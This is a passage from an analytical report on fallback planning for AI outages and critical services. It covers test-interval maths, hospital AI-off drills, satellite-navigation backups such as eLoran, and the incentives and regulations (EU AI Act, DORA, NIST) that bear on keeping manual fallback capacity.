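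### How often to test

A standby generator can break without anyone noticing until the next test. Suppose such failures happen at a rate of λ a year and tests take place every T years. A failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The backup is therefore broken for about λT/2 of the time. If λ is 0.1, or one failure every ten years, yearly tests leave it broken about 5% of the time. Tests every three years leave it broken about 14% of the time. (The formula gives 15%, because it is slightly too high when λT is not small.)

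More frequent tests reduce this share but cost more. Let c be the cost of a test, q the number of times a year the organisation needs the backup, and L the loss if it is broken when needed. The yearly cost is then:

c/T + λTqL/2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer, while the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λqL))

Suppose a test costs $50,000, the organisation needs the backup once every five years (q = 0.2), and a failure would cost $50 million. With λ at 0.1, the best interval between tests is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 years, or about four months.

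| Time between tests | Yearly cost of tests | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $600,000 | $42,000 | $642,000 |
| 4 months | $150,000 | $167,000 | $317,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 1 year | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| 3 years | $17,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,517,000 |

The organisation doesn't need exact figures, because testing every six months instead of every four adds only about 10% to the total. And because the formula takes a square root, a loss four times as large as the organisation guessed only halves the best interval. Cheaper tests should be run much more often. If automation cuts the cost of a test from $50,000 to $500, the best interval falls to about 11 days. Grigorev's nightly test of the course platform's backup makes sense for the same reason.

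The failure rate is usually the hardest number to estimate. An organisation whose fallback has passed three yearly tests can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failing a test is below 63%. If ten similar hospitals pooled their results and passed all 30 tests over three years, that limit would fall to about 10%. They should also share details of their failures, because another hospital may have the same expired password or missing form.

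Most tests check only part of a fallback. Suppose a cheap monthly test detects 70% of failures and a full yearly test detects all of them. With λ at 0.1, the fallback is broken about 1.8% of the time, compared with 5% if the organisation runs only the yearly test. If it runs only the monthly test, the failures that test misses accumulate, and after ten years there is a 26% chance that the fallback has at least one.

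The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated to the events that make the backup necessary, which was not true in Texas. It covers only repairable faults. If a plan needs three sorters at night and the hospital employs one, testing more often won't fix the shortage.

### Choosing an AI-off drill

In an **AI-off drill**, staff do real or simulated work with the AI system switched off. A hospital downtime drill is broader, because staff also practise working without patient records, test results or other computer systems. The hospital needs both, because an AI supplier's outage would leave staff with their ordinary software, while a ransomware attack could disable all their systems at once.

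Suppose an AI-off drill takes 43 hours of staff time, which costs about $2,000 at $47 an hour. A change such as a redesigned form or the departure of the person who knew the procedure breaks the fallback every two years on average. The hospital needs the fallback for a serious outage once every two years, and would lose $100,000 if it didn't work. The formula then gives an interval of 0.4 years, or about five months, between drills. Even then, the fallback would be broken about 10% of the time, so the hospital should also look for cheap ways to find faults between drills, such as checking the printed forms each month.

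Drills of different sizes find different faults:

| Drill | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff talk through an outage | Nobody knows who may switch off the AI | The printer doesn't work |
| Staff sort a simulated queue | They sort too slowly or misjudge urgent cases | Real patients and phone calls interrupt them |
| One department works without AI | Its fallback cannot meet the service target | Two departments are counting on the same spare nurse |
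| The whole hospital works without AI | Departments compete for staff, and some products contain AI that nobody had listed | Staff cannot keep going for weeks |

A hospital can start at the top of the table and move down as it fixes the problems each drill reveals. Switching off AI across the whole building makes little sense if the previous drill showed that nobody could find the forms. But a hospital that never goes beyond the first two drills knows only that its staff understand the plan and can sort scans, and their individual practice sessions already show that they can sort scans.

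An announced drill can make a fallback look better than it is, because staff have time to prepare. If the night manager knows a week ahead, an extra sorter may be on duty and the forms may be ready beside the printer. But a surprise drill is risky as a first attempt, because nobody knows yet how badly it might go. The hospital could announce the exact time of the first drill, give only the month for the next, and later tell nobody except a safety supervisor on each shift. It should also vary the time, because a fallback that works on Tuesday morning may fail at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when one person is sorting scans alone.

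A real outage is a free, unannounced test if somebody records what happens. When the AI fails for three hours, the hospital can note how long staff took to switch over, how long urgent patients waited and how much of the plan staff ignored. It should postpone the next drill only if the outage used the parts of the fallback that the drill would have tested. For example, an outage at the AI supplier at noon doesn't test whether staff could work at night without the hospital's own login system.

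### What counts as a pass

Staff often finish a drill with the feeling that they coped. The hospital needs a stricter standard, written down before the drill. For the scan queue, staff could pass if they meet all these conditions:

- They start sorting by hand within ten minutes of losing the AI.
- A radiologist sees every suspected stroke or bleed within 40 minutes.
- Staff place at least 80% of the urgent test cases correctly.
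- Nobody uses the AI, including through a phone or another department's software.
- Staff clear the backlog and return to the AI without losing or duplicating any cases.

The first condition is similar to "time to safe manual control" in the 72-hour proposal. The second comes from the hospital's service target. The last is easy to forget because people want to leave once the AI is running again.

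A single drill provides few urgent cases. If 12 arrive and radiologists see all of them on time, the true share of late cases could still be as high as 22%. To test more cases, the hospital can add stored scans with known answers to the queue, marked in the records so that nobody treats them as real patients. If radiologists see 60 urgent cases, all on time, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The cases from one night are not fully independent, though, since the same tired person may have sorted all of them.

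Observers should record every improvised solution, even when staff pass the drill. If a nurse reached the on-call radiologist only because she happened to have his private number, the plan failed at that point. A drill before the ransomware attack could have shown Hillel Yaffe Medical Center that it needed document templates.

A failed drill is useful only if somebody has to repair the fault and repeat the test. PJM's ten-day retest suits a faulty starter motor, but a hospital may need longer to train another sorter. Until staff pass, the hospital should have temporary cover, such as a second person on call. Managers should not punish staff for failing, or the next drill will be easier and its results reported less honestly.

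### When the test does harm

Tests can damage what they are meant to protect. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup diesel generators took over. A grid controller asked the engineers to delay the test by several hours, so a less prepared night shift carried it out, with the reactor unstable and some protective systems switched off.

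The risks of an AI-off drill in a hospital are far smaller, but patients bear them. At the error rates assumed earlier for live practice, full-day drills without AI lead to about one extra misplaced bleed every 17 days on average. Running the software out of sight reduces this risk, as it does in live practice, but then the drill won't reveal that the printer depends on the software. The hospital can keep the software running out of sight when it measures sorting, then turn it off in a separate drill, at a quiet time with extra staff on hand, to check what else stops working.

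Everyone also needs to know when to stop the drill. The supervisor might restore the AI if any suspected stroke or bleed has waited 30 minutes, which leaves ten minutes to meet the target. The hospital should test beforehand that it can turn the AI back on quickly. It should also postpone the drill if the emergency department is unusually full or a key person is ill. A drill that stops early counts as a failed test, but the hospital still learns where the problem is.

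A test can also leave the fallback broken. Workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant tested the backup cooling pumps about two days before the 1979 accident and probably left valves shut afterwards. The shut valves kept water from the pumps from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. In a hospital, someone might use the last printed forms in a drill and forget to replace them. If 1% of tests leave the fallback broken until the next test, that adds one percentage point to the time it is unavailable, however often staff test it. A second person should therefore check after each test that everything is back in place.

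The interval formula can include this kind of harm. In the earlier example, suppose each $50,000 test also has a one-in-500 chance of causing a $10 million accident. That adds an expected $20,000 to the cost of each test, and the best interval rises from just under four months to four and a half. This risk therefore justifies only slightly fewer tests, though it may justify spending more to make each one safer.

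## Backups for satellite navigation

The United States closed its general-purpose backup for satellite navigation in 2010, before it had a replacement, and in 2026 it still has no nationwide substitute. Britain also lost its backup and is now paying to build a new one. By contrast, the grid operator PJM pays power stations to stay able to restart the grid, and stops paying a station that fails its test.

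Satellite navigation is free to use, nearly always available and more accurate than the methods it replaced, so most users have had little reason to keep anything else. An organisation with a good AI system is in a similar position.

### Position and time from the same signals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of about 30 American satellites that carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a receiver can calculate its distance from a satellite using the signal's travel time. Three distances would be enough to fix its position if it had a perfect clock. A phone's clock isn't nearly accurate enough, so the phone uses a fourth satellite to calculate the clock's error. Finding its position therefore also gives the receiver a very precise time.

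Europe, Russia and China run similar systems, and engineers call all of them global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. They provide positioning, navigation and timing, or **PNT**.

Many organisations need only the time from satellite navigation. Mobile phone networks use it to keep transmissions from interfering with one another, and stock exchanges use it to record the order of trades. According to CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020), a precision of 65–240 nanoseconds would meet every timing need of critical infrastructure. In *Prioritizing PNT*, a presentation for the UK's National PNT Office, Brammer (2026) concluded that losing timing would harm infrastructure more than losing positioning.

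A site can keep time on its own clock for a while. If the clock runs fast by one part in a trillion, it gains 86 nanoseconds a day and is off by more than 240 nanoseconds within three days. A clock ten times as steady takes about four weeks to drift that far. A stock exchange that only has to stay within 100 microseconds of the correct time could in principle use the first clock for three years.

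### Jamming, spoofing and solar storms

Navigation satellites are so far away that their signals are weak when they reach the ground. A small transmitter nearby can jam the signals by drowning them out. Spoofing is broadcasting false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. Solar storms disturb the upper atmosphere that the signals pass through, and can affect a whole continent at once.

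Jamming resembles an AI outage because the receiver usually shows that it has no position. Spoofing is more like the faulty sepsis tool because the receiver keeps showing plausible but false positions. Brammer lists persistent spoofing of ships in the Strait of Hormuz and intense jamming in Ukraine, with disruption to civil aviation in central Europe.

The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) describes two smaller hypothetical incidents in England. If someone jammed satellite navigation signals around the port of Dover for a day, ferries would slow down and more than 850 lorries would form a queue over 10 kilometres long. The study puts the loss at up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through in a day, but most of those goods would only arrive late. Spoofing near Heathrow would cost about £1.3 million. Arriving flights would probably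 be unaffected because landing procedures there don't use satellite navigation.

### How the United States lost its backup

Loran (long-range navigation) uses ground stations that broadcast powerful low-frequency pulses. A receiver finds its position by comparing when the pulses arrive. The Allies built more than 70,000 receivers in the Second World War, and Loran later covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). Loran-C, the version the United States used until 2010, was accurate to within about 460 metres. An enhanced version, eLoran, uses better clocks and local corrections to reduce the error to 10–20 metres.

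CISA recounts that a US presidential commission warned in 1997 about relying on GPS alone, and that a 2004 directive told the Secretary of Transportation to acquire and maintain backup capabilities. In February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced that eLoran would be the national backup. The next administration considered Loran-C obsolete and expected to save $190 million over five years by closing it. On 8 February 2010 the Coast Guard switched off the American signals, and crews later demolished some of the masts that eLoran could have used.

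The decision had a reasonable basis, since GPS was free and far more accurate than Loran, and few people still had a Loran receiver. But nobody had built the backup the government had promised two years earlier.

Congress then asked for a series of studies. In its 2020 report, CISA recommended that users protect themselves against temporary outages, for example with their own clocks or by postponing work. For longer outages, it wanted the government to encourage users to buy several sources of PNT on the open market. It could not specify one national backup for position because users' needs differ too much. Its reliance on the market is hard to defend, however, because it also found that users were unlikely to adopt alternatives more widely unless these were cheap or offered something GPS lacked, though subsidies or regulation could change that.

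In *Complementary PNT and GPS Backup Technologies Demonstration Report*, Hansen, Mackey and colleagues (2021) tested how products from 11 companies performed without GPS. Six used radio signals from the ground, two used low-orbit satellites, two sent the time through optical fibre, and one combined maps, motion sensors and short-range radio. In one test, equipment had to keep time for 72 hours, and in another it had to receive a time signal in a basement.

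In *Commercial eLoran Capability* (2023), the U.S. Department of Transportation concluded from these tests that no single product could meet every need, and that it would be "inefficient and anticompetitive" for the federal government to fund a particular one for other users. On this view, companies should choose and pay for their own backups.

The department published an action plan the same year. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American charity that campaigns for GPS backups, summarised it in *DOT Complementary PNT Action Plan* (2023). The government would start buying services to protect itself in mid-2024, and everyone else would remain responsible for their own protection. Under the plan, the department awarded nine companies $7.2 million for field tests, according to Transportation Today's *U.S. Transportation Department awards $7M for positioning, navigation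 and timing technology companies*. The awards averaged about $800,000 each, which is enough for trials but not for a national service.

In March 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the use of radio frequencies, opened an inquiry into technologies that could complement GPS. A year later, official policy still favoured using both. Martin (2026), in *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update*, called for tougher GPS systems and tested, trusted complements, and warned that a bad complement makes things worse. In November, the Space Force hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide PNT from low orbit, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026).

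### Britain builds a new one

Britain ran a trial eLoran service for ships from 2014, but it depended on transmitters in neighbouring countries, which closed at the end of 2015. The one remaining British station could broadcast the time, but a receiver needs several stations to find its position. In 2017 the consultancy London Economics estimated that reviving a usable network of three masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, according to RNTF's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017).

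Brexit ended the government's access to the secure service of Galileo, the European system, so it first considered a British satellite system. It cancelled that project in 2020 because of its cost and scope. It later made one department responsible for the whole risk and set up the National PNT Office there. According to Brammer, the office's rules require planners to assume that satellite navigation will be unavailable for at least 30 days, and any new system must depend on it as little as possible.

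On 19 November 2025 the UK government announced £155 million for positioning, navigation and timing. It allocated £71 million of this to begin work on eLoran, £68 million to a National Timing Centre, £13 million to monitoring interference and £3 million to research on sending time signals by satellite, according to *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. In March 2026 it announced a £180 million programme for the timing centre, which will distribute the time free over the air, the internet and fibre, according to *Cutting-edge timing technology to protect vital services*. The two sums for the centre add up to the £248 million in the government's *UK Space Strategy*, published in September 2026.

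Brammer says the Treasury has approved more than £450 million for PNT from 2025 to 2030, but this is hard to confirm from the strategy's figures. The strategy's spending on the timing centre, eLoran, monitoring, satellite time transfer and European Space Agency programmes comes to about £394 million. Adding its £205 million for quantum research brings that to about £599 million, so the £450 million must cover some other combination.

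eLoran itself is at an early stage. RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* reports a commitment to six fixed stations, while Brammer's plan for timing cables shows connections to three. The other stations could receive the time by satellite, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) estimated that the contract would start in April 2027, with the first service in early 2028 and full service in 2030. That would give the contractor about eight months to provide the first service.

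The government has been buying equipment to receive the signals. Find a Tender, its procurement website, lists an £800,000 contract for eLoran antennas and receivers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) describes a £200,000 purchase of prototypes from Chronos Technology. Chronos is the only company developing a suitable system, so reviving the backup also means rebuilding the industry that supplies its equipment.

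Users will have to prepare too. In October 2026 the government advised the maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). It has also commissioned a standard for resilient positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), according to RNTF's *UK Resilient PNT Standard Development* (2026).

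### The options compared

The ranges and accuracies in this table are rough, because they depend on the equipment and the place.

| Option | What it backs up | Range | Accuracy | Independent of GPS? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran | Position, but not height, and time | 1,000 km or more from a station | 10–20 m with local corrections | Yes, if stations get the time another way | £71 million to begin the UK network, plus receivers |
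| Fibre timing | Time | Wherever the cable runs | Nanoseconds, with suitable equipment | Yes, if its clocks are | £248 million for the UK timing centre, plus connections |
| Low-orbit satellites | Position and time | Worldwide | Metres to tens of metres | Often not | Many satellites, or a subscription |
| Inertial systems | Position | Anywhere | Good at first, then worse | Yes, after a known starting point | A few pounds for a phone sensor, tens of thousands for an airliner's system |
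| US aviation beacons | Aircraft navigation | About 130 km at 5,000 feet | About 1 km at a distance of 60 km | Yes | Upkeep of about 590 beacons |

An eLoran station needs an accurate clock, and the easiest way to set one is with GPS. Clocks set this way would drift when GPS failed. This would be a common-cause failure, but it would appear only after the clocks had run on their own for some time. Britain plans to send the time to its stations from the National Timing Centre by fibre and satellite link.

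Low-orbit satellites are closer to the ground than GNSS satellites, so their signals can be stronger and harder to jam. But Brammer reports that every low-orbit option the office considered relied on GNSS in some way, for instance to find the satellites' positions. A severe solar storm could also affect both kinds of satellite. A buyer should ask how long a low-orbit service would stay accurate if GPS stopped.

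An inertial system measures a vehicle's acceleration and rotation and uses them to work out where it has gone. No one can jam it from outside, but its errors build up. If a sensor misjudges acceleration by 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by about 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. That may be accurate enough to get a lorry through a jammed area, but not to guide a ship for a week.

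The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has kept a smaller version of its old system. It is cutting its network of radio beacons from about 900 to about 590 by 2030. The remaining beacons should let an aircraft that loses GPS over most of the country reach an airport within 185 kilometres and land there without GPS. CISA cites the FAA as an example of a user that can keep operating safely during a disruption, though with fewer flights. The FAA has in effect set a service target and kept enough beacons to meet it. Pilots still have to know how to use the beacons, and the 747 crews who no longer practised with them made many errors.

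### What a week without satellites would cost

Brammer estimates that a week's disruption to satellite navigation would cost the UK £7.4 billion. The 2023 study puts the cost at £7.64 billion for a week and £1.42 billion for a day. Emergency services, roads and shipping account for 88% of the weekly loss. Ambulances would take longer to reach patients, and automatic cranes at ports would shut down.

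The same study values the benefits of satellite navigation at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week. Losing it for a week would therefore cost about 29 times what it is worth in an ordinary week. The study calculates the benefit by comparison with a world that had never adopted the technology, but calculates the loss for a world that already relies on it. The two figures don't cover exactly the same uses, but much of the gap exists because people who depend on satellite navigation can't return overnight to alternatives they gave up, such as paper maps.

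Aviation is the exception because aircraft have other ways to navigate. Its loss for the week is £4 million, only slightly more than its ordinary weekly benefit of £3.6 million. The study assumes that existing backups work as planned, so the small loss illustrates the value of a good backup but doesn't prove that aviation has one.

The British figure may be much too high. CISA cites an estimate that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States $1 billion a day, or up to 50% more at a bad time of year. The British loss averages about $1.4 billion a day, which is about ten times as large relative to the economy, since the British economy is roughly a seventh of the size. The researchers used different methods, and people would adapt during a longer outage, but this may not fully explain such a large difference.

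### Is £90 million a year a good price?

Spread over five years, the programme's £450 million cost is £90 million a year. If the programme halved the £7.4 billion loss from a week-long outage, it would save £3.7 billion per outage. It would then be worth its cost if the yearly chance of such an outage were above 90/3,700, or about 2.4%, which is equivalent to one outage every 41 years.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even chance per year |
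|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| The equipment lasts 15 years and costs £20 million a year to run | 1.4% |
| The outage lasts 30 days with the same daily loss | 0.6% |
| Users also spend £50 million a year on receivers | 3.8% |
| The backup prevents only a tenth of the loss | 12% |
| The outage lasts one day | 13% |
| A week's outage costs a tenth as much, as the US estimate suggests | 24% |

The assumption that a backup would halve the loss may also be too optimistic. According to the 2023 study, suitable technology could cut the weekly loss by almost 50%, but only users who have that technology would benefit. Excluding quantum research, more than half of the British spending in the strategy goes to the timing centre, which can't help an ambulance driver find an address. Satnavs and port cranes would need eLoran receivers, and hardly any have one. Until receivers are common, the backup may prevent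 closer to a tenth of the loss than half.

The economic case for the timing centre is strongest for a long outage, which the £7.4 billion figure doesn't cover. The study estimates that a week's outage would cause no losses in finance because traders' clocks would keep good time, and it assumes that mobile networks could cope too. After 30 days, however, many clocks would have drifted too far.

Nobody knows the chance of either kind of outage. Dyer (2026), in *Summary of Testimony of Lisa Dyer*, told Congress that GPS had had no system-wide outage since it became fully operational in 1995. Even if those 31 years are a fair guide to the future, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 9%. The record also gives little information about the risk from a war or an exceptional solar storm. A backup would also reduce losses from shorter and more local disruptions,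 which are more likely, so the break-even figures leave out some of its benefits.

### Ground stations, tougher receivers or a mixture

Supporters of eLoran argue that a backup should differ as much as possible from the system it backs up. eLoran's signals are powerful and come from the ground, so whatever stops GPS is unlikely to stop eLoran. In *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*, science minister Vallance (2025) said the British government was funding ground systems instead of its own satellites because of this greater resilience. He added that eLoran can reach places underground and underwater. Inside GNSS argues that a good backup also makes an attack on GPS less tempting.

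Some supporters have a financial interest. The government's announcement quotes praise from Roke, which has received government funding for its eLoran antennas and receivers. RNTF relies on donations and has corporate members.

Dyer, who represents the GPS Innovation Alliance, a trade association that prefers backups in space, argued that ground systems have limited reach, are exposed to natural disasters and could leave rural areas waiting for coverage. Dyer added that manufacturers would have to build receivers that work with different national systems, because their customers travel. These are real drawbacks, especially for aircraft and ships that cross oceans. But the alliance's members include Garmin and Apple, which would have to add the receivers, and Xona and TrustPoint, which are building low-orbit systems. Dyer also asked Congress to recommend that the FCC approve Xona's application.

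Tougher receivers are a third option. An antenna can block signals from the direction of a jammer, and a receiver can check whether a signal is genuine if the satellite supports this. Galileo satellites do, but Dyer acknowledged that even the newest GPS satellites give civilian users no such protection. Users can buy better antennas without waiting for a national programme. These measures work against jamming and spoofing, but they are useless if the satellites stop transmitting.

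CISA and the Department of Transportation would let users choose their own mixture of backups. This suits users with very different needs, such as a port and a phone company. However, London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that companies buying time signals don't gain enough from better protection to justify paying for it, even when an outage would cause widespread economic damage.

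The two sides are closer than they may appear. *Resilient PNT*, a 2026 RNTF presentation, lists seven "policy myths", including both the claim that the market will provide the backup a country needs without government help and the claim that the government has to build it. A government could, for example, pay a company to run the service, which would attract investment without the government having to own the masts.

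### Closing a backup before its replacement works

Closing the American Loran system has so far saved money. The expected saving of $38 million a year comes to about $600 million over 16 years, and GPS has not failed in that time. Keeping Loran might still have been worthwhile. If it could have prevented a tenth of a $30 billion loss from a 30-day GPS outage, it was worth $38 million a year as long as the chance of such an outage was above about 1.3% a year. But with so few receivers in use, Loran might have prevented less than a tenth of the loss.

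The government mistakenly treated an announced replacement as if it already existed. It chose eLoran in 2008 and closed Loran-C two years later, without building eLoran or keeping all the masts. It gave up the option of a cheap upgrade as dependence on GPS was growing. It could have mothballed the best sites for a fraction of the cost of broadcasting while it decided.

A hospital faces the same choice when it wants to cancel its old scan-sorting program because a second AI model will soon be available as a backup. It should keep the old program until the second model has passed a drill, with the main AI switched off, in every department that would need it. If the old program costs too much, the hospital can follow the FAA and keep only enough capacity to handle urgent scans.

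Keeping backup equipment is not enough if users have abandoned it. By 2010, a Loran signal was little help to a ship that had discarded its receiver. The hospital should therefore test the old program before renewing its licence and, if the program fails, spend the licence fee on another fallback.

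## Who pays for fallback and who can require it

When a hospital's scan-sorting software fails and there is no fallback, the hospital bears only part of the loss, because patients wait longer and neighbouring hospitals take in extra cases. But the hospital would pay the full cost of a fallback, so it may turn one down even when the total benefit to everyone affected would exceed that cost. Governments, insurers and customers can change that decision by requiring fallback, paying for it or making it expensive to go without.

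### Why firms buy too little

Suppose a serious outage happens once every two years and does $100,000 of damage, $20,000 to the hospital and $80,000 to patients and neighbouring hospitals. Suppose also that practice for the hospital's 25 sorters costs $31,000 a year and would prevent all of that harm. The practice would prevent an average loss of $50,000 a year, but only $10,000 of that would be the hospital's own, so a hospital that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

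Competition adds to the problem. If two outside firms bid to sort the hospital's scans and only one employs standby staff, that firm's bid will be higher, and the two services will look the same until the AI fails. The hospital could ask both firms for the results of a recent fallback drill, but a buyer who has never been through a long outage may not think to ask.

Firms also have less reason to prepare for failures they share with their competitors. A bank whose systems fail alone may lose customers to other banks. If every bank's systems fail at once, customers have nowhere to go and each bank can blame the supplier, so each loses less business than it would have alone. The public suffers more, because no other bank can take over the work. European banks could well face this situation. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that half of what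 large banks spent on outsourcing critical work went to only 30 outside providers.

A manager who buys a good fallback may see no visible benefit from it. If the chance of a serious outage is 10% a year, a manager who stays for three years has a 73% chance of seeing none. Cutting the standby capacity, however, improves this year's accounts.

### Why governments hesitate

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on AI. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest that governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires too many people to cooperate. The US government would have to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies, build early warning systems and quickly inform the organisations at risk. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made this difficult. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can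 do it alone, and it is morally satisfying because the companies that create the risk bear the burden.

The essay is about the misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its explanation also seems to fit fallback. One organisation, PJM, runs the black-start scheme. Britain began to fund a backup for satellite navigation after making one department responsible, whereas the United States left users to arrange their own. These three cases suggest, but don't prove, that putting one body in charge helps.

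Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. The costs then fall on others, and their essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses among those that currently lack the capacity to defend themselves. A levy on AI suppliers could shift some of the cost to them, though they would probably raise prices to cover it.

The essay opposes "extraordinary" government action, which it describes as restricting an activity before any harm has occurred, burdening people who are not directly responsible, and bypassing the normal process of government. A law that made hospitals keep a fallback would restrict them before any harm had occurred. But it would apply to the organisations that run the service, and a parliament could pass it in the ordinary way. By these criteria, it would be a much milder step than banning the release of a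 model.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The scan-sorting software would probably count as a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight, *Article 15* on robustness, and *Article 26* on the duties of organisations that use these systems.

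None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

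Banks and other financial firms in the EU have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since 17 January 2025, a start date that Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the EU published the act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published suggested actions for organisations that use generative AI. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the framework these actions accompany is voluntary.

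| Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Suppliers must enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Suppliers may make a system robust through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans | Same dates, but backup is optional |
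| AI Act, Article 26(2) and (5) | Users must assign competent, trained overseers, and suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk | Same dates |
| DORA, Article 28(8) | Financial firms must have tested exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions | Binding now |
| DORA, Article 30(3)(f) | Contracts for those services must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working | Binding now |
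| NIST, action GV-6.2-003 | Rehearse plans for incidents involving outside suppliers' AI | Voluntary |
| NIST, action GV-6.2-006 | Have policies to test and manage fallback, which may include manual processing | Voluntary |

### The right to stop and the duty to carry on

Once the AI Act's duties begin, the person on duty at 3 a.m. should have a way to stop the scan software, and the hospital will have to suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers patients. But these three articles don't require anyone to be able to sort the scans once the software is off. A hospital without staff who can do this has a reason not to look closely for faults, because finding one could oblige it to stop its own service.

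The Act requires overseers to be competent, but someone can be good at supervising software without being able to do its work. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* argues that such laws may not even secure good supervision, because they require a person to be present but "fail to operationalize the capacity for oversight". In Htin's example, a 2021 air crash in Indonesia, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

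Htin would treat a hospital as negligent if it used diagnostic AI without training its staff in simulations for when the AI is wrong. Such training comes closer to preparing a fallback, but staff could pass it by recognising that the software had failed and still be unable to sort the queue themselves.

Firms can also comply only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart shows who is responsible for the software but doesn't show what that person can do.

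DORA comes closer to requiring banks to stay able to do the work. Under Article 28(8), a bank must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. Its exit plan must cover moving the work to another supplier or back in-house. Under Article 42(6), supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, but they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans.

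But a bank could satisfy much of this by lining up a second AI supplier, which would not help if both failed at once. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business running, but Article 28(8) does not specify that people must be able to do the work. In December 2025, BaFin, the German financial supervisor, issued guidance on applying DORA to AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*. According to QA Financial, BaFin asks firms to assess how dependent they are on each vendor, make sure they can move their models and training data, and keep credible exit strategies.

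Many banks will find a credible exit hard to arrange. The ECB reported that 82% of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced to external providers at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so about 78% of the outsourced critical functions had no easy exit of either kind. These figures cover all kinds of outsourcing and date from before DORA applied, so they describe the banks' starting point and can't show whether the law has worked.

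Galletti and Goldman, in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, describe a similar gap in manual fallback at banks. Banks have cut back their older manual processes as they reorganised work around AI, and may no longer have the staff or skills to use them at scale. Their continuity plans still look robust because they list manual reviews and alternative procedures.

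### Six ways to get more fallback

In the earlier example, practice costs the hospital $31,000 a year and saves it $10,000, so an outside body has to make up the $21,000 difference.

| Instrument | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | DORA's exit plans | A firm files a plan that nobody has tried |
| Payment for availability | PJM's black-start units | A unit passes its test in mild weather and fails in the cold |
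| Public provision | Britain's new eLoran network | The government builds it, but users don't buy receivers |
| Liability | Negligence claims after an accident | A firm names an overseer to take the blame |
| Insurance | Steam boiler insurers' inspections | A firm ticks the right boxes on the application form |
| Supervisory stress test | The ECB's 2024 cyberattack test | A bank describes its recovery plan without using it |

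A mandate works only if the expected penalty is large enough and inspectors check the fallback itself. If an inspector visits every five years on average, the fine for having no fallback would have to exceed about $105,000 to change the hospital's decision. If the inspector only reads documents, the hospital can avoid the fine by spending $2,000 on a written plan. Pilots' licence checks are harder to satisfy with paperwork because an examiner watches the pilot fly.

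**Payment for availability** must be at least $21,000 a year in this example. Patients and neighbouring hospitals would gain $40,000 a year, so a health authority could justify paying that much. Like PJM, it should stop paying when a test is overdue. Of the six schemes, PJM's has the best record of keeping standby capacity available, though no regional blackout has required its full use.

Public provision makes sense when building one backup for everyone is much cheaper than building many separate ones, as with a national time signal. It works less well for practising manual fallback, because each hospital has its own forms and computers. A public backup also lasts only as long as the government funds it. Users of Loran, a radio navigation system, lost the service when its funding ended.

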